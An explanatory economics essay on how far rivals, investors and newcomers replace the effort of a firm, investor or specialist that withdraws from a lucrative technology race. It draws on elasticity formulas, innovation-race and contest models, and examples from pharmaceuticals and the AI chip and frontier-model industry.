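# Why stopping one investor or developer rarely slows a technology with a large market prize

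## What does it mean for others to fill the gap?

When a technology promises large profits, several firms usually work on it, drawing on investors, specialists and suppliers who could just as well go to a rival. If one firm stops, some of its effort moves elsewhere. Whether stopping that firm slows the technology or only changes who builds it depends on how much of the effort moves and who gets it. Climate scientists and careers advisers each have their own name for this problem.

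In an invented example, four firms, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each spend $100 million a year developing a pill for the same liver disease. The first to succeed can expect to earn about $6 billion. Campaigners who think the pill is dangerous persuade Dogwood to quit, and it closes its programme for good. Within a few months, Dogwood's main investor has bought a stake in Birch, and eleven of its chemists work at Cedar. The contract laboratory that ran Dogwood's trials has empty slots, which Alder books at a discount. A year later, the three remaining firms together spend $60 million a year more than they would have if Dogwood had stayed.

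The $6 billion is the *market prize*, the profit that whoever develops a technology first or best can expect to earn from it. Dogwood's exit doesn't change it, because just as many people have the disease and their insurers will pay just as much. The campaigners achieved a *local intervention*, a measure that stops or discourages some investors, developers, researchers or places and leaves the rest free. A *common rule* binds every participant in a field at once. A ban on testing this kind of compound in people would be a common rule if it applied everywhere that the four firms, or a fifth, could run a trial. A national ban is therefore a local intervention unless the whole field is in that country.

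The *replacement share* is the fraction of the withdrawn money, purchases or effort that others replace. Dogwood withdrew $100 million a year and the others added $60 million, so the share is 0.6. The share is 0 if nobody fills the gap and 1 if others fill all of it.

That number depends largely on *elasticity*, the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by one percent. Suppose one of Birch's chemists resigns on principle, and Birch has to offer slightly better pay to replace her. If a 1 percent rise in pay brings 2 percent more chemists into the field, the supply of chemists has an elasticity of 2. That supply is elastic, and somebody will probably take her place. If the same rise brings in only 0.2 percent more, supply is inelastic, and Birch may well fail to replace her. The supply of investors' money works the same way, with the return a firm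 has to offer as the price.

*What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, an essay by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers what happens when a person joins a field. The newcomer pushes pay down a little, so some employers hire more and some other workers leave. On balance the field gains between zero and one job, and exactly half a job if supply and demand respond equally strongly. A resignation has the reverse effect. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because measured elasticities for particular occupations are scarce and disagree. One study that the essay cites put the elasticity of nurses' supply to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1.

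### Four things that "slowing" can mean

The campaigners wanted to slow the pill down. They might have wanted total spending on it to fall, the pill to arrive later, or fewer people to take it. For a technology that keeps improving, arriving later means that the *frontier*, the most advanced level that any developer has reached, advances later. A fourth outcome is that the same pill arrives on the same day but is sold under Birch's name. Nobody campaigns for this, but it can look like success from outside.

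The fourth can happen without any of the others. Suppose Dogwood was a month ahead when it quit, and Birch bought its trial data, hired its team and took over its investors. Spending soon returns to $400 million, the pill reaches pharmacies when it would have anyway, and doctors prescribe just as much of it. The campaigners can point to a closed laboratory, but the only lasting change is which company leads.

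A leading firm that stops research can quickly lose its lead to competitors. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates the leading AI firm stopping all research while its competitors keep investing at their usual rate, and the leader's market share falls from 25 percent to nearly nothing within three years. This is good evidence of how much a firm would lose by stopping, but it doesn't show whether rivals would spend more to replace the leader's research, because the simulation fixes their investment in advance.

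The arrival date also depends on more than total spending. If Dogwood was mostly repeating Alder's experiments, its exit cuts spending by $100 million a year without delaying the pill. If Dogwood had the one team that understood the molecule, the other firms might replace the whole $100 million and the pill might still come two years late. So a replacement share of 1, measured in money, does not guarantee that others have replaced the progress. Even a cut that nobody offsets can cause a surprisingly short delay. In the model of AI development in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, halving the share of computing power that goes into research moves the arrival of the most advanced systems only from 18 months to 22.1.

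Use of a technology also changes at a different pace from its development. *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (The National, 2026) reports a survey in which 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, while use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) stayed below 10 percent in almost every function. Generative AI accounted for 5.7 percent of working hours in August 2025. These figures are more than a year old in a fast-moving field, but they show so much room for wider use that it would keep rising for a good while even if the frontier stood still. Use can also fall while development continues. If health insurers refused to pay for the liver pill, its use would collapse even though laboratories kept working at the same pace, at least until the firms realised that the prize had gone.

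People who call for a slowdown do not always say which of these they want. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, is fairly clear in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asks for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly, which would mean a later frontier, though he adds that progress will still seem fast. Spending and use could both keep growing under such a policy.

### The world without the withdrawal

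Suppose an encouraging trial result had already led Alder, Birch and Cedar to plan to raise their joint annual budget from $300 million to $330 million. After the campaign stops Dogwood's spending, they spend $390 million. The campaigners will say they cut spending by $100 million a year, the amount Dogwood used to spend. A sceptic with access to the firms' accounts might say the cut was only $10 million, because all four firms spent $400 million before and the remaining three spend $390 million now.

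Both are wrong. Had Dogwood stayed, the field would have spent $430 million (the planned $330 million plus Dogwood's $100 million), but it actually spends $390 million. The campaign cut the field's spending by $40 million a year, which is the $100 million Dogwood withdrew less the $60 million that others added because of the withdrawal.

The effect of a withdrawal is counterfactual: it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the withdrawal. Neither the amount withdrawn nor the change from one year to the next measures that difference. Nobody can observe the world without the withdrawal, so somebody has to estimate what the $330 million would have been.

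Governments routinely make this comparison. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, requires officials to keep a "business as usual" option throughout an appraisal as the benchmark for the others. It also tells them to look for displacement, where a gain in one place comes with a loss nearby, as when a subsidy draws businesses from the neighbouring district.

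The closest relative of the replacement share is carbon leakage, a measure from climate policy. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, covers the case where some countries cut their emissions and others do not. It defines leakage as the increase in emissions outside the acting countries divided by the reduction inside them. The replacement share is the same fraction, with Dogwood in place of the acting countries and spending in place of emissions. The IPCC describes two routes for leakage, and both have a counterpart in the drug case. Production moves to places with weaker rules, much as Dogwood's investor moved to Birch. Lower demand for fossil fuel in the acting countries also makes fuel cheaper for everyone else, who then burn more of it, much as Alder picked up laboratory time at a discount. A later IPCC definition, reproduced under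 *leakage effect* in the glossary of IPBES, the biodiversity panel, adds that the reduction is measured "relative to a baseline" and that increases elsewhere offset it "to some degree". In the drug case, the baseline is the world without the measure, and anyone arguing about replacement has to find out how much of the reduction is offset.

(The vocabulary is a trap, incidentally. In *The Green Book* "leakage" means effects that spill out of the target area, and its example is a welcome one: extra policing in one district also reduces crime next door.)

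The same comparison is familiar from career choice. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same people, so the difference she made is smaller than 100 lives. People in jobs that others consider harmful use similar reasoning to argue that their work makes no difference, because someone else would do it if they didn't. The essay objects that this claims too much. The argument shows that the true effect is smaller than the direct one, but not how much smaller. "Someone else will" is consistent with a replacement share of either 0.6 or 0.99, and the difference between them matters a great deal when deciding whether a campaign is worth running.

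A single withdrawal can have an expected effect even if it is usually too small to change what anyone in the market does. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a wage that falls from $15.01 to $15.00 when one person joins a field. Most of the time, employers may not react. But if there is an even chance that the one-cent drop leads a firm to hire one more person, the expected effect is half a job. Likewise, when a small investor sells a few shares in Dogwood, the sale usually changes nothing but occasionally tips a decision, so its effect should be judged by the average over those cases.

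### Three ways to fill it

Existing rivals can expand, as Alder did when it booked the extra trial slots. New firms can also enter. A fifth company that thought four competitors were too many might join once there are only three. Finally, the money and staff freed by the withdrawal can move elsewhere, as Dogwood's investor and eleven chemists did. This money and staff often go to the expanding rivals and new firms, so an estimate has to avoid counting the same effort twice. A chemist who moves from Dogwood to Cedar is one replacement, even though she is part of both the staff who moved and Cedar's growth.

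Others fill the gap only if someone has both a reason to step in and the ability to do so. The claim to test is therefore that the replacement share rises with the size of the market prize and the number of able substitutes.

Amodei makes a strong version of this argument for AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Amodei describes a prize of trillions of dollars a year and a recipe for building powerful systems that is simple enough for many companies to follow. Amodei heads a company that builds such systems and so has an interest in believing this, which doesn't make it false but is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere. Amodei's position has also shifted. The January essay called even substantial slowing untenable. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected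 stopping or pausing but wanted legislation to control the pace, alongside steps that Anthropic would take by itself.

One of those steps is a local intervention that Anthropic has imposed on itself. It has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that this is substantial, because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, with Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind the American ones. Those short gaps also mean that several able substitutes are close by. Six weeks could be enough for a rival to take the lead, and whether the frontier itself moves later depends on what rivals do in the meantime. The proposed law would be a common rule, at least for the companies it covers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar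 la IA de frontera* gives the reasoning that self-regulation is not enough when a single company that ignores it could endanger the public.

Mint's opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* gives another reason to expect substitutes in AI. Laboratories can hire one another's staff, who bring the techniques they know with them. The column also notes that the lead in AI models already changes hands regularly.

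Good pay doesn't always attract able substitutes, though. 80,000 Hours argues that it depends on the field. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for barristers and doctors, so when one person declines a place, the next applicant takes it and replacement is almost complete. In banking and consultancy, where skills transfer easily, one more entrant probably adds less than half a job. In charities, whose workers care about the cause and don't leave over a small drop in pay, the figure is probably more than half. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has struggled to find people who meet its criteria, so gaining or losing one suitable recruit changes the number of filled jobs by nearly one. The essay bases these estimates on theory and offers no measurements, but they suggest where the claim could fail for a technology with a huge prize. If only Dogwood's chemists know how to make the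 molecule, and they don't join another firm when Dogwood closes, the $6 billion prize will attract plenty of firms, but none will be able to replace Dogwood soon.

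## How much of a withdrawal do others replace?

The 0.6 in the liver-pill example was invented. In a real market, anyone who knows how strongly buyers and sellers react to price can estimate the replacement share of a small withdrawal with a short calculation.

Take a seller who provides s percent of some input, such as money or skilled work, and then stops. Let S be the elasticity of the supply that remains, and D the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. At the old price, buyers now want s percent more than the remaining sellers offer, so the price rises, say by p percent. The rise draws S × p percent more from the remaining sellers and leads buyers to cut their purchases by D × p percent. The price settles once these two responses together close the gap:

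S × p + D × p = s, which gives p = s/(S + D)

The other sellers have then added S × p, which replaces a fraction S/(S + D) of the amount withdrawn, s. The total has fallen by D × p, which equals s × D/(S + D).

If a buyer with s percent of purchases leaves instead, the price falls by the same p percent. Other buyers then take D × p percent more, and sellers produce S × p percent less. Other buyers therefore replace D/(S + D) of the lost purchases, and the total falls by s × S/(S + D) percent. These are the formulas for a seller leaving with S and D swapped, so when supply barely responds to price, a seller is hard to replace and a buyer is easy to replace.

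### Money, chips and specialists

The following illustrations use made-up elasticities. In the first, S = 9 and D = 1, and investors who supply 10 percent of a field's money withdraw. The *cost of capital*, the return a company must offer investors to obtain their money, rises by 1 percent, for example from 10 percent a year to 10.1. Other investors put in extra money worth 9 percent of the old total. This replaces 90 percent of the withdrawal, so the field's funding falls by 1 percent.

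Nine is a guess, but a high number makes sense for money. One investor's dollar buys the same laboratory time as another's, and nobody has to retrain to move it. Most fields also use such a small share of the world's savings that a slightly better return attracts much more money. Studies of divestment can test this more directly.

In AI, which is no longer a small field, S seems to depend on who is borrowing. 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* reports that borrowing costs jumped in October 2026 for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily. Yet Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that Elon Musk's company SpaceX secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips while investors were selling shares in companies like CoreWeave. A supplier can also step in where lenders hesitate. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva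 sus compromisos* (2026) describes guarantees of up to $105 billion that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has given for a data-centre complex in Ohio. OpenAI will lease the buildings, and Nvidia may have to pay if OpenAI doesn't. A lender unwilling to rely on OpenAI alone might lend with Nvidia's backing.

Now suppose a company that buys 10 percent of all AI chips stops buying, with S = 0.25 and D = 1. The price falls by 8 percent, other buyers take 8 percent more, and manufacturers make 2 percent fewer chips. Other buyers have then replaced 80 percent of the lost purchases.

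S is low here because a chip factory takes years to build, and an owner who has already paid for one has little reason to leave it idle when prices dip. TSMC of Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers at a ceremony in Arizona in 2026 that he had no more wafers (the silicon discs on which TSMC makes chips) to share. A few minutes later, Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, asked him on stage for more. Wei blamed suppliers of chip-making machines for delivering too few, and 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家催設備 幽默點名在場供應商* adds that these suppliers are short of parts, including memory chips.

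In a shortage like this, other buyers are already waiting for any capacity that one gives up. 聯合新聞網's *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁* recounts that when Broadcom's chief executive asked TSMC's Wei for extra capacity as a friend, Wei replied that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were his friends too. Capacity has also moved from one set of customers to another. The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia stopped making H200 chips for China and used their capacity at TSMC for its newest hardware. When the American government approved H200 exports to China, TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) had predicted a shift in the opposite direction, with Chinese orders competing directly against those of existing customers.

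The 80 percent figure may even be too low, because it rests on the assumption that the price falls when a buyer leaves. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that he would keep prices stable even though the company could not meet demand (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*). If the price is fixed and customers are queuing, a departing buyer's chips go to the next customer in line, so the factory makes as many as before and the replacement share is 100 percent.

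Prices move more freely in the rental market. Between January and October 2026, the rent of an H200 rose by 160 percent and that of the older H100 by 35 percent, according to Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, as reported by Asianet Newsable. The rent of an old chip normally falls. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the H100's rise to companies that could not get enough of the newest chips and turned to the H100, which dates from 2022. These figures don't measure S, but they show a lot of unmet demand, which is reason enough to expect other buyers to take most of what one buyer gives up.

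Others replace a smaller share of the loss when specialists withdraw. If 5 percent of specialists refuse to work on a technology, with S = 0.5 and D = 1, pay rises by 3.3 percent, others replace a third of the lost work, and the total falls by 3.3 percent. This withdrawal is half the size of the other two, but it reduces the total by more than either.

### How scarce are researchers?

People need years to learn a specialised field, so higher pay brings in few newcomers at first. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the American government spent more on research, a significant part of the extra money went into higher pay for scientists, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. Most research spending is pay, so conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent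 too high. According to an article about the study, *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise, which makes it more likely that the government's money caused the rise and not a general boom in engineering.

A newer paper, *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025), sorts American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 into 132 research fields. As a stand-in for what inventors could expect to earn in each field, it uses the market value of the field's patents, estimated from how share prices moved when the patent office announced each one. When that value rose by 1 percent, the amount of work inventors did in the field rose by only 0.14 percent. The response to the same 1 percent rise has also weakened, from 0.17 percent before 1996 to 0.07 percent since. Over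 ten-year periods it was somewhat stronger, between 0.12 and 0.3 percent, because students can choose a different field even if their professors can't.

The table puts some of these elasticities into the formula, assuming D = 1.

| Research fields | S | Others replace, if researchers leave | Others replace, if an employer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, 1970–2019 | 0.14 | 12% | 88% |
| All fields, 1996–2019 | 0.07 | 7% | 93% |
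| All fields, highest ten-year estimate | 0.3 | 23% | 77% |
| Electronic circuitry | 2.27 | 69% | 31% |

The last two columns differ so much because employers buy research work and researchers sell it. When Dogwood closes, its chemists still want jobs in chemistry, so their pay dips a little and rivals hire most of them. If the same chemists left the field for good, hardly anyone would take their place. Goolsbee found a related effect among employers, where government spending bid up scientists' pay and so crowded out some private research. If that spending ended, some of the private research should return, though pay may fall more slowly than it rose.

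These percentages are rough. Share prices are an imprecise guide to what an inventor will earn, which tends to make people look less responsive than they are. Fields also vary widely, as electronic circuitry shows. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite a survey of undergraduates in which a 1 percent rise in an occupation's expected earnings made a student 0.74 percent more likely to choose it, but occupations are much broader than research fields, and undergraduates have not yet specialised.

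The assumption that D = 1 also matters. The market prize appears in neither formula, so it can affect the replacement share only by changing the elasticities. A firm chasing billions may hardly reduce its hiring when pay rises, which would mean a lower D. If D is 0.2 instead of 1, and S is 0.14, others replace 41 percent of the researchers who leave instead of 12 percent. But the replacement of a departing employer falls from 88 percent to 59 percent, because rivals whose hiring depends little on pay don't hire many more people when pay falls (unless they already have vacancies they can't fill). So in this model, whether a bigger prize increases replacement depends on who leaves.

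### When one person resigns

In an economic essay, 80,000 Hours calculates that one extra worker adds D/(S + D) of a job to a field, where S and D are the elasticities of labour supply and demand, and that a resignation removes the same amount. It expects both elasticities to be low and roughly equal for qualified doctors in Britain, because hospitals can only partly substitute nurses and people who have trained for that long rarely leave medicine over pay. Each doctor then adds about half a job, close to Gregory Lewis's separate estimate of 0.6. Commenting under *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. That range is too wide to settle many arguments, since it means others replace between 20 and 80 percent of a resignation.

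Sometimes people queue for jobs, as buyers do for TSMC's chips. The essay's example is the garment industry in Asia, where a minimum wage keeps pay above the level at which everyone who wants a job could find one. When a worker leaves, someone in the queue takes the job, so the worker is fully replaced.

Seniority also affects how much of a withdrawal others replace. Britain's cap on training places makes medical students easy to replace. No such cap sets the number of working doctors, so a doctor who quits does affect that number. As people advance and specialise, the market model fits them less well, and losing one comes closer to losing a full job's worth of work. Departures should therefore matter more to a laboratory that depends on a few experts than to one that can train new staff in a few months.

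Whoever fills a vacancy may leave another one behind. Suppose Birch replaces the chemist who resigned by hiring from Cedar, which also works on the liver pill. The pill still has one chemist fewer, because Cedar is now short. If Cedar then hires from a vaccine company, the pill regains its lost chemist, but vaccine work loses one. The vaccine company may hire a new graduate or the chemist who left Birch. If it hires the chemist from Birch, two people have swapped fields, and each technology continues at about its old pace.

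In its 2015 essay, 80,000 Hours gives these ripple effects as one reason it is hard to say how replaceable a particular person is. They also call for caution with elasticities measured at a single employer. One study of Norwegian teachers estimated the elasticity of their supply to an individual school at 1.4, but some of the teachers a school attracts with better pay would otherwise teach at another school. A specialist can be easy for one firm to replace even when replacing them is very hard for the field as a whole.

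### Where the formula fails

The simple formula works for small withdrawals but overstates how much others can replace after large ones, because the remaining sellers start from a much smaller base. If the elasticities stay constant, the total after a seller leaves is (1 − s)^(D/(S + D)) times the old total, with s now written as a fraction. If TSMC, with 90 percent of the most advanced chips, shut down, and S were still 0.25 and D still 1, the simple formula would predict a 72 percent fall in the number of these chips. The exact formula gives a fall of 84 percent and a price more than six times as high. Elasticities shouldn't be expected to stay constant over such a large change, so even the 84 percent figure is only a rough indication of how inaccurate the simple formula can be.

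The formula also gives every dollar, chip or chemist the same value as any other of its kind. This is nearly true of dollars but much less true of people, because employers usually hire the best candidate they can get, and the 2015 essay points out that the next one may be a good deal worse. If the newcomers in the specialist example did only 60 percent as much useful work as the people they replaced, others would make up a fifth of the loss instead of a third. Extra money also does little for a laboratory that can't find people to hire.

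With more time to respond, more people can train as specialists, so S rises and others replace more of those who left. When a buyer leaves, however, a higher S means that others replace less of its purchases, because manufacturers who would have kept their factories running for a year can decide not to build the next one. If S for chips rose from 0.25 to 2 over several years and D stayed at 1, others would replace only a third of a departing buyer's purchases, and the total would fall by 6.7 percent instead of 2 percent.

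Chip supply does grow given time. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* puts TSMC's expected capacity for advanced packaging, which joins AI chips to their memory, at more than 130,000 units a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that by late October 2026 Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, with most of it due in later years. A buyer who left today would barely change the orders Nvidia has already placed, though a large buyer who left for good might well change its next ones.

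Finally, the formula assumes that firms respond only to prices, but real competitors also respond to one another. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that established firms hire researchers partly to make them too expensive for newcomers. In their data, fewer new firms later enter industries where established firms spend more on research, and the link is stronger where researchers are scarce. This is only a correlation, but if the explanation is right, closing an established firm's laboratory would free researchers for newcomers who couldn't afford them before, some of whom might make better use of them.

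## What happens in an innovation race when one competitor leaves?

In the supply-and-demand formula, Alder reacts to Dogwood's exit only because chemists and laboratory time become cheaper. But Alder also has one fewer rival for the $6 billion, which could lead it to put more or less effort into research. Economists study this with models of an *innovation race*, a contest in which several firms spend on research and the first or best takes most of the prize.

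In the standard model, a firm's spending buys it some chance of making the discovery in each month of the race. Suppose each of the four firms, working alone, would need eight years on average. If all four work at once, the first discovery comes after two years on average. The firm that makes it takes the whole prize, V. The model assumes that past effort doesn't improve a firm's chances, so a firm that has searched for five years is no closer to the discovery than one that has just started.

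If Dogwood leaves and the other three carry on as before, the expected wait rises from 2 years to 2.67 years. Whether they would carry on as before depends on when they pay their costs.

### Paying up front or paying as you go

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays for all its research at the start, and finds that a firm spends less when it has more rivals. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) has each firm pay a fixed cost at the start and a running cost until somebody makes the discovery. Under these assumptions, a firm spends more when it has more rivals.

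When one firm leaves, the others speed up in Loury's model and slow down in Lee and Wilde's. Economists call rivals' efforts *strategic substitutes* if the others do more when one firm does less, and *strategic complements* if the others also do less.

To see where the difference comes from, write h for the rate at which Alder's research produces the discovery, a for the combined rate of its rivals, and r for the interest rate. If Alder pays x up front, its expected profit is

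V × h/(a + h + r) − x

The fraction is Alder's chance of winning, reduced a little because a later prize is worth less. Alder has paid x whoever wins, so it only cares how much another dollar adds to the fraction. In a crowded field a dollar adds little, because somebody else will probably get there first. With Dogwood gone it adds more, so Alder spends more. (A firm whose rate exceeds that of all its rivals together, by more than the interest rate, reacts the other way and relaxes when one of them leaves. That can't happen among identical firms, but it could where one company dominates.)

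If x is instead a yearly bill that stops when the race ends, and F is the fixed cost, Alder's expected profit is

(V × h − x)/(a + h + r) − F

If a rival finds the molecule first, Alder now stops spending as well as losing the prize. Until someone finds it, a dollar Alder spends this month buys the same chance of finding it this month, however many rivals there are. The number of rivals affects how much Alder loses by waiting. If Alder fails this month, it still has a good chance next month against one slow competitor, but with ten competitors, one of them may find the molecule before then. Alder therefore has more reason to hurry when the field is crowded, and somewhat less after Dogwood leaves.

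In symbols, Alder raises its budget until h′ × (V − W) = 1, where h′ is the extra discovery rate that one more dollar a year buys and W is the value of still being in the race. Having fewer rivals raises W, which reduces Alder's gain from winning today, V − W.

The table shows how much this can matter. It assumes that a firm must quadruple its spending to double its discovery rate, that firms don't discount the future, and that four firms would need two years on average to make the discovery.

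| How the remaining three pay | Change in each firm's discovery rate | Expected wait | Share of lost progress replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't react at all | 0 | 2.67 years | 0 |
| Up front (Loury) | +9% | 2.45 years | 27% |
| As they go (Lee and Wilde) | −7% | 2.86 years | −20% |

A replacement share below zero means that the other firms add to the loss. When firms pay as they go, Dogwood's exit delays the pill by more than the loss of Dogwood's work alone would, because the other three slow down too. When firms pay up front, the other three replace 56 percent of Dogwood's money but only 27 percent of its progress, because each extra dollar adds less progress than the last. The discovery still comes later than it would with four firms.

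Real firms pay some costs up front and others as they go. Alder pays for its laboratory before it knows who will win, but it can stop a trial on the day Birch gets the patent. An AI company with a ten-year lease on a data centre is closer to paying up front, while one that rents chips by the month is closer to paying as it goes. Working out which effect is stronger would require a detailed look at a firm's contracts, and the answer could differ between two firms in the same race.

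Both models are also hard to apply to a firm that quits halfway because, as the economist Reinganum pointed out, their firms choose their spending only once. The models therefore compare a race that starts with four firms to one that starts with three. If Dogwood leaves in the second year of a race with up-front payment, Alder has already made its only choice. A real firm could increase its budget at that point, but neither model covers that. Levin and Reiss, who study how market structure and research spending affect each other, call many models of this kind "stark and highly stylized". Such models are more useful for identifying what determines the effect of a firm's exit than for predicting that effect.

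### A contest with simple arithmetic

The effect of the number of firms is easier to see in a simpler contest, where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, measured in money. A firm that provides a quarter of the effort has a one-in-four chance. One reason to use this rule is that it also holds in Loury's race, as Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) explain in *Tournaments with a Standard*.

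A firm that spends x when total spending is X can expect to earn V × x/X − x. It keeps spending until the next dollar brings in one dollar, which happens when V × (X − x)/X² = 1. If all n firms are identical, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and the total is V(n − 1)/n. The table sets V at 100.

| Firms | Each spends | Total | If one leaves, the others replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 88% |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 56% |
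| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 25% |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | −100% |

When four firms become three, the departing firm withdraws 18.75. The other three each add about 3.5, or 10.4 in all, so total spending falls only from 75 to 66.7. When three become two, the remaining firms replace only 5.6 of the 22.2 withdrawn. When one of the last two leaves, the survivor can win with almost no effort, so the field loses both firms' spending. This last case is exaggerated because the contest ignores when the prize arrives, whereas a real firm with a $6 billion pill in reach would want to start selling it.

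In general, the others replace 1 − n/(n − 1)² of what the leaver spent. This share rises with the number of able substitutes but doesn't depend on the market prize V, so only half of the claim from the start holds for a fixed set of firms. A bigger prize makes every firm spend more, but it can raise the share replaced only by attracting more firms.

Firms in this contest choose their budgets without seeing one another's. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2018) studies firms that choose in turn, with later firms seeing what earlier ones have spent. Early firms then spend more to discourage later ones, and total spending rises. Five firms that choose in turn spend more than 24 that choose in secret. By the same method, three firms that choose in turn spend about 79, more than the 75 that four firms spend in secret. A race could therefore speed up after losing a competitor if the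 remaining firms began to publish their budgets when it left.

In a different kind of contest, the remaining firms make up all of the lost spending even if nobody new joins. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models firms that pay to test candidates, such as prototypes, one after another until they find one good enough to submit. The best submission wins. If firms can test as many candidates as they like, their total spending equals the prize whether two firms compete or ten. Suppose the prize is 100 and each test costs 1. With four firms, each keeps testing until it finds a candidate in the top 4 percent, which takes 25 tests on average. With three firms, each keeps testing until it finds one in the top 3 percent, which takes about 33. Total spending averages 100 in both cases.

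If a firm runs its tests one at a time, 33 tests take longer than 25, so the winning design may arrive later even though the remaining firms have replaced all the spending of the firm that left. And if a deadline limits the number of tests, the firms together spend less than the prize is worth. Losing a rival can then make each remaining firm either more selective or less selective.

### When newcomers can join

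The example so far assumes that no new firm can take Dogwood's place. Under *free entry*, new firms join as long as they expect to profit. In the simple contest, each of n firms wins V/n on average and spends V(n − 1)/n², which leaves it V/n². If it costs F to enter, firms join until V/n² falls to about F. The number of firms is then roughly the square root of V/F, rounded down.

When the prize V is 100 and the entry cost F is 6.25, four firms enter. If Dogwood leaves, a newcomer that takes its place can expect to earn 6.25 before the entry cost, just enough to cover that cost and make joining worthwhile. The four firms then spend 18.75 each, which brings the total back to 75, so the replacement share is 1.

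If the campaigners had instead halved the prize, only two firms would enter, and they would spend 25 between them. Getting rid of one firm achieves nothing in this example, while halving the prize cuts total effort by two-thirds. (How closely real research budgets follow the prize is an empirical question, and the contest can't answer it.)

By 1980, economists had models of research in which the number of firms wasn't fixed in advance. In one by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, which Gilbert (2006) describes in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, new firms keep investing in a cheaper way of making a product until one more could not cover its research costs. Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2014) prove a much more general result in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry*. If firms can enter freely, the total amount of research stays the same when one firm changes or leaves, provided that at least one newcomer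 that only just finds it worth joining is in the race both before and after.

In their proof, the most a marginal newcomer can earn depends on the total research in the field and falls as that total rises. Firms keep joining until the most such a newcomer can earn equals its cost of entry, which happens at only one total. Dogwood's exit changes neither the newcomer's cost nor what it can earn at a given total, so total research has to return to its old level.

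The result holds whether the firms' efforts are substitutes or complements, and Anderson and colleagues apply it to the race in which firms pay as they go. Alder may slow down when Dogwood leaves, but this makes the race even more attractive to outsiders. Once enough of them have joined, Alder returns to the same effort as before. If some firms pool their research, more outsiders also join, and the expected date of the discovery stays the same.

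This is the strongest theoretical case that a local intervention doesn't work, but it also shows why a rule that applies to every firm might. Total effort is unchanged after one firm leaves only because the intervention doesn't affect the marginal newcomer. A rule that raised the cost of entry for everyone from 6.25 to 11 would leave room for three firms instead of four, and total effort would stay at 66.7.

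Competitors might welcome a rule that slowed them all. In Loury's model, each firm ignores how its research lowers its rivals' chances, so with a fixed number of firms, they all spend more than would be best for them as a group. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, similarly finds that breakthroughs come sooner than firms would choose if they decided together, in a model where each firm can choose any pattern of likely discovery dates, at a cost. Both results hold without the shared danger that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add to their race in *Racing to Ruin*.

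### Would anyone take the empty place?

The proof depends on several assumptions. One is that firms' profits don't affect demand for the product they are developing, which seems harmless for a liver pill. Another is that the number of firms can be a fraction. *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019) avoids this assumption by letting many tiny firms enter, and gets the same result. Requiring a whole number of firms isn't much of a problem for exits anyway, because if the race was worth joining for Dogwood, it is worth joining for an identical firm that takes Dogwood's place.

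The assumption that an identical firm exists is doubtful. Suppose the best-placed outsider has no chemists who know the molecule, so it would have to pay 12 to enter instead of 6.25. It would expect to earn only 6.25 as the fourth firm, so it stays out. The total then stays at 66.7, and the only replacement is the 56 percent from existing rivals. Anderson and colleagues find the same pattern in their general model. When newcomers' entry costs differ, a firm that competes harder raises the total, which implies that one that competes less lowers it.

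The result also describes the long run, so it doesn't show how long a newcomer needs to hire a team and learn what Dogwood knew.

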